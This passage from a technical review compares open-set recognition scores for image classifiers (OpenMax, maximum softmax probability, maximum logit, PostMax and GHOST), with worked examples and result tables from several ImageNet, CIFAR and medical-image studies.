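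This reordering can be valuable, but it doesn't require a Weibull. Dividing each distance by the average distance in its class, or replacing it with its rank among the class's training distances, would also reorder inputs across classes. A test needs a control of this kind to show whether the Weibull's shape matters. The comparisons discussed below don't include one, so they can show whether OpenMax works but not whether the Weibull is the reason.

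OpenMax also combines distances with logits, which lets it reorder inputs within a class. It even differs from MSP when every F is zero, since the unknown class then has a logit of zero and adds 1 to the softmax denominator:

e^(v₁) / (1 + Σ e^(v_i))

The logits (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) both have a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.665. OpenMax adds a logit for the unknown class, which is zero when every Weibull probability F is zero. With this extra zero, the maximum probabilities are 0.610 and 0.665. Part of any improvement over MSP could therefore come from the extra zero, and running OpenMax with every F set to zero would measure that part.

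### GHOST, a per-class method without a tail fit

In *GHOST*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) replace the extreme value fit with a Gaussian model of each class. One of them, Terrance Boult, had helped to develop OpenMax and the extreme value machine (EVM). The group objects that a fit to a few extreme values is sensitive to outliers and mislabelled images, that the settings of such methods take a lot of work to tune, and that a single distance is a crude summary of a long list of features.

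An outlier can change a Weibull fit to the tail much more than a Gaussian fit to all the images. If κ is fixed at 1, the fitted λ is the average amount by which the tail distances exceed τ. Suppose the tail has 20 distances that exceed τ by 2 on average, and a mislabelled image increases the largest by 20. λ then rises from 2 to 3, or by 50%. In a Gaussian model of 1,000 images, moving one image from the mean to ten standard deviations away raises the standard deviation by only about 5%.

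GHOST works as follows:

1. For each class, take the correctly classified training images and compute the mean μ_d and standard deviation σ_d of every deep feature d.
2. For a new input, look up the predicted class and add up the deviations from its means, S = Σ |φ_d − μ_d|/σ_d.
3. Divide the top logit by S to get the score γ, and reject the input if γ is below θ.

Suppose a network has three deep features, which for cats have means of 4, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The cat logit weights the features by 2, 1 and 3.

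| Input | Features | Deviations | S | Cat logit | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5, 1.5, 0.1 | 1, 1, 0.5 | 2.5 | 11.8 | 4.7 |
| Unknown object | 6, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 5 | 11 | 18 | 1.6 |

The maximum logit ranks the unknown object above the cat, and GHOST reverses this ranking. The third feature is off by only 1 but contributes most to S because it hardly varies among cats. Euclidean distance would give more weight to the first two features, which are each off by 2.

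GHOST has no tail size or distance measure to choose. It stores two numbers per feature for each class, or about 10 megabytes for 1,000 classes and 1,280 features.

Rabinowitz and colleagues argue that a threshold on γ is consistent with open-set theory, under which a score should fall with distance from the class mean. But γ need not fall to zero. If an input's features are the cat means multiplied by a factor a above 1, its logit is 9a and S is 6(a − 1). As a grows, γ falls towards 1.5 but never below it, so any threshold under 1.5 accepts points arbitrarily far away in that direction.

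The evidence for the Gaussian assumption is also weaker than it looks. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested each feature of each class for normality, which took 1.28 million tests for one large transformer. They used Holm's procedure, which limits the chance of even one false rejection to 5%. The tests rejected normality for 2.79% of the distributions, or about 35,700, and they consider this rate normal at 95% confidence. But if all the distributions were normal, Holm's procedure should produce almost no rejections. Passing is also only weak evidence that a distribution is normal, because the procedure requires strong evidence to reject normality.

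GHOST may not need the assumption that features are Gaussian, because it never computes a Gaussian probability. It uses the means and standard deviations to scale features, which is reasonable whatever their distribution. DenseNet-121, an older convolutional network, had the highest share of normality rejections, at 8.27%, and GHOST did poorly on it. But DenseNet-121 was also the least accurate of the four networks tested for normality, so the cause of GHOST's poor performance isn't clear.

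### Five scores on the same networks

Van den Bergh and colleagues ran MSP, the maximum logit, OpenMax, PostMax and GHOST on identical networks in 2026. For the ImageNet tests, they trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, for 120 epochs. For CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, which have 10 and 50 unknown classes, they trained a smaller network and averaged the results of five trials.

Bisgin and colleagues describe the three ImageNet protocols. In P1, all the dog classes are known, and the unknown classes are very different from the known ones. P2 divides the hunting dog classes into known and known unknown classes. P3 divides each of several broad groups into known, known unknown and unknown classes.

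The table gives AUOSCR in percent for networks trained with cross-entropy. The accuracy column shows how many known images the plain network classifies correctly without rejection.

| Test | Accuracy | MSP | OpenMax | Maximum logit | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet P1 | 77.4 | 75.6 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| ImageNet P2 | 74.0 | 64.9 | 66.3 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 69.1 |
| ImageNet P3 | 85.7 | 78.1 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
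| CIFAR+10 | 97.0 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 94.4 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR+50 | 97.1 | 90.4 | 91.2 | 92.5 | 90.7 | 90.0 |

OpenMax beats MSP in four of the five tests, by 0.7 to 1.4 points. It never beats the maximum logit, though the two tie on P3, and the maximum logit needs no fitting or search.

AUOSCR cannot exceed accuracy, which leaves little room for improvement on P1, where MSP is only 1.8 points below that limit. On P2 it is 9.1 points below. There, OpenMax scores 1.4 points higher than MSP, the maximum logit 3.6 points higher and GHOST 4.2 points higher.

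OpenMax also lowers the limit slightly, because it changes some correct labels. Its accuracy without rejection is 77.0% on P1, 73.7% on P2 and 85.3% on P3, which is 0.3 to 0.4 points below the plain network's. The lower accuracy probably explains its small loss on P3, where its AUROC is the same as MSP's.

The maximum logit has a different problem on P3, where its AUROC is higher than MSP's (87.7% against 86.4%) but its AUOSCR is lower. The difference between AUROC and AUOSCR is the share of pairs in which a misclassified known image outranks an unknown one, which is 9.8% for the maximum logit and 8.3% for MSP.

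The differences are larger at a strict threshold. The next table gives the share of known images that the system both accepts and classifies correctly when it may accept only 1% of unknown images.

| Test | MSP | OpenMax | Maximum logit | PostMax | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet P1 | 53.4 | 65.0 | 64.1 | 65.9 | 71.4 |
| ImageNet P2 | 21.8 | 24.5 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 30.3 |
| ImageNet P3 | 21.4 | 20.9 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 20.1 |
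| CIFAR+10 | 63.8 | 67.8 | 72.5 | 64.6 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR+50 | 54.2 | 58.4 | 61.1 | 51.8 | 11.6 |

OpenMax gets its best results here. On P1, it keeps 11.6 points more than MSP and slightly more than the maximum logit, a difference that barely shows in the areas. On P3, MSP beats every other method. GHOST does very badly on the CIFAR tests even though its areas there are respectable, so a small share of the unknown images must have had very high GHOST scores.

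The ImageNet results come from one trained network per protocol and training method, so there is no estimate of how much they would vary between training runs. A gap of 0.2 points could easily be due to chance. On CIFAR+10, the standard deviation across the five trials is about one point for both MSP and OpenMax, which is larger than the gap between them. However, some of that variation comes from the choice of classes, which affects both scores alike.

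Van den Bergh and colleagues trained networks with four other methods, three of which use known unknown examples. Across all five training methods and three ImageNet protocols, OpenMax has a higher AUOSCR than MSP in 10 of 15 cases, by at most 2.0 points. The maximum logit scores higher than OpenMax in 11 cases and the same in one.

OpenMax helps most when a network has an extra output for known unknown classes and the developer chooses the threshold on validation images. The next table gives the accuracy for such networks, with equal weight on each known and unknown test image:

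| Protocol | MSP | OpenMax | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 79.0 | 87.4 | 88.7 |
| P2 | 65.2 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| P3 | 70.7 | 77.1 | 77.5 |

The validation images include the classes used to train the network's extra output. The network probably gives those images very low known-class probabilities, so a low threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) looks safe during validation but later accepts unknown images. OpenMax avoids most of the resulting loss in performance, and the maximum logit avoids slightly more.

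### Feature length and the choice of distance

The version of OpenMax in these tests uses the cosine distance between deep features, which depends only on their direction. An input whose features point in the right direction but are a tenth of the usual length therefore gets the same Weibull score as a typical input.

This discards useful information if unknown inputs have shorter features, as they did in these cross-entropy networks. The maximum logit keeps that information, and GHOST responds to features that are too short or too long. Van den Bergh and colleagues call such scores magnitude-aware. They cite *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2025), which compared 12 methods and also found that magnitude-aware scores generally do better.

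OpenMax's low ranking may therefore be partly due to the distance measure. Van den Bergh and colleagues tuned the tail size, α and the multiplier but kept the distance measure fixed. A Euclidean or combined distance might have narrowed the gap on P2, where all three magnitude-aware scores beat OpenMax by at least 2.2 points.

PostMax complicates the explanation because it divides by the feature length, which should have removed helpful information on these networks, yet it still beat the maximum logit on P2 and P3. The direction of the features must have separated known from unknown images well enough without the length. OpenMax also uses direction, but it compares φ with the class mean, whereas PostMax compares φ with the weights the network learned for the class.

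Training can also make feature length unreliable. Outlier exposure and objectosphere train the network to give known unknown examples short features. If these examples look like a known class, the features of that class shrink too, which van den Bergh and colleagues call magnitude collapse. They demonstrated this with handwritten digits as known classes and letters as known unknowns, since "i" and "l" are easy to confuse with 1. With these two methods, the system accepted and correctly classified between 58.1% and 88.7% of the 1s, depending on the rejection score, compared with 94.1% to 97.6% with cross-entropy.

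The same problem appeared on P3, where PostMax was 1.2 points below MSP on the objectosphere network but 0.8 points above it with cross-entropy. All three cases in which OpenMax beat the maximum logit involve one of these two training methods, so ignoring feature length helps when training has distorted it.

### Why the rankings differ between studies

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested GHOST on public networks already trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. MAE-H is a large transformer, and ConvNeXtV2-H is a convolutional network. The table again gives AUOSCR in percent.

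| Unknown images | MAE-H: MSP | MAE-H: maximum logit | MAE-H: GHOST | ConvNeXtV2-H: MSP | ConvNeXtV2-H: maximum logit | ConvNeXtV2-H: GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other ImageNet classes, easy | 72 | 67 | 75 | 72 | 68 | 74 |
| Other ImageNet classes, hard | 69 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 65 | 72 |
| NINCO | 78 | 73 | 81 | 75 | 73 | 79 |
| OpenImage-O | 76 | 71 | 84 | 79 | 77 | 83 |

GHOST leads in every comparison, beating MSP by 2 to 8 points. The maximum logit was 3.6 points ahead of MSP on P2 but is 2 to 5 points behind it here.

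The number of classes is a more likely cause of the reversal than tuning or architecture. Cruz and colleagues found that unknown images produced long features, which inflate the maximum logit, in networks with 1,000 classes, and the three ImageNet protocols use only a fraction of those classes. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study tested it by changing only the number of classes. Tuning can't be the cause, because neither score has any settings. Architecture alone is an unlikely cause, since van den Bergh and colleagues repeated P2 with a transformer, Swin-B, and saw a relative order similar to ResNet-50's.

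GHOST's advantage is large at a practical threshold. Rabinowitz and colleagues measured how many unknown images a system accepts when it keeps 95% of the accuracy it would have without rejection. On MAE-H with OpenImage-O, GHOST accepted 17% of unknown images, while MSP and the maximum logit each accepted 39%.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also measured how unevenly rejection affects the known classes. At a threshold that accepts 10% of the OpenImage-O images, the standard deviation of the correct classification rate across classes was 17% of the mean for GHOST, 38% for MSP and 52% for the maximum logit. Scaling scores class by class should make rejection more even, since it keeps a single threshold from rejecting most of a difficult class. OpenMax fits each class separately for the same reason, but they left it out of their main comparison, citing the poor results of OpenMax and the EVM in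 tests by Bisgin and colleagues.

Bisgin and colleagues used the same ResNet-50 networks to test five methods on P1 to P3: MSP, the maximum logit, OpenMax, the EVM and PROSER, which fine-tunes the network and adds outputs for unknown inputs. Most methods worked well on the negative classes available in training but poorly on new ones, especially in the harder protocols. The EVM's poor results there don't contradict its early success on ImageNet, because Rudd and colleagues didn't compare it with a threshold on the network's own outputs.

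The two studies of P1 to P3 seem to disagree about training with known unknown examples. Bisgin and colleagues conclude that the entropic open-set loss, which is outlier exposure with a different weight on those examples, improves almost every method. Van den Bergh and colleagues warn against outlier exposure when known unknown classes resemble known ones. Their figures for the change in AUOSCR, compared with cross-entropy training, show that both can be right:

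| Protocol | MSP | OpenMax | Maximum logit | GHOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | +1.8 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| P2 | +2.0 | +0.8 | −1.6 | −1.5 |
| P3 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | −1.0 |

Outlier exposure improves every score on P1 and worsens every score on P3. On P2, it improves MSP and OpenMax but worsens the two magnitude-aware scores. Bisgin and colleagues single out OpenMax as a method that exploits better-trained networks, which is consistent with OpenMax's gains on P1 and P2.

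A high rank on a public leaderboard doesn't reliably carry over to other networks. NNGuide, which multiplies a network's confidence by the input's similarity to a sample of training images, led the ImageNet leaderboard of the OpenOOD benchmark when Rabinowitz and colleagues ran their tests. On MAE-H with the NINCO images, its AUROC was 55%, compared with 83% for MSP. GHOST's OpenOOD results also depend on the network. For unknown images similar to the known classes, its AUROC was 80.8% with the transformer ViT-B-16 and 85.0% with Swin-T. For very different images, the figures were 90.8% and 91.1%. In tests on ConvNeXtV2-H with pictures of places, MSP was slightly ahead of GHOST, 83.2% to 82.7%.

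Sharma and Mourya (2026), in *Beyond the Simplex*, compared 11 scores, including OpenMax, MSP and the maximum logit, on frozen networks with only eight deep features. They used three tests built from CIFAR images and two from medical images, with five splits of each. OpenMax was never the best score for any of the five. With cross-entropy training, the best score was one of these:

| Test | Best score | AUROC |
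|---|---|---|
| CIFAR+10 | ODIN | 87.1 |
| CIFAR+50 | ODIN | 86.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | ODIN | 72.2 |
| Blood cells | MSP | 87.1 |
| Colon tissue | Distance ratio | 85.3 |

ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the image before computing a softmax probability. The distance ratio divides the distance to the nearest class mean by the average distance to the other means. This ratio, which uses no Weibull fit, did best on colon tissue, but with another type of network on CIFAR+50 it was 21.3 points behind MSP. How useful distances are depends heavily on the data and the network.

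The choice of network can affect AUROC more than the choice of score. Sharma and Mourya's best AUROC on CIFAR+10 is 87.1%, while plain MSP reached 93.7% on van den Bergh and colleagues' networks. The two tests may use different classes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the 6.6-point gap is about eight times the 0.8 points that OpenMax added to MSP's AUROC on the stronger network.
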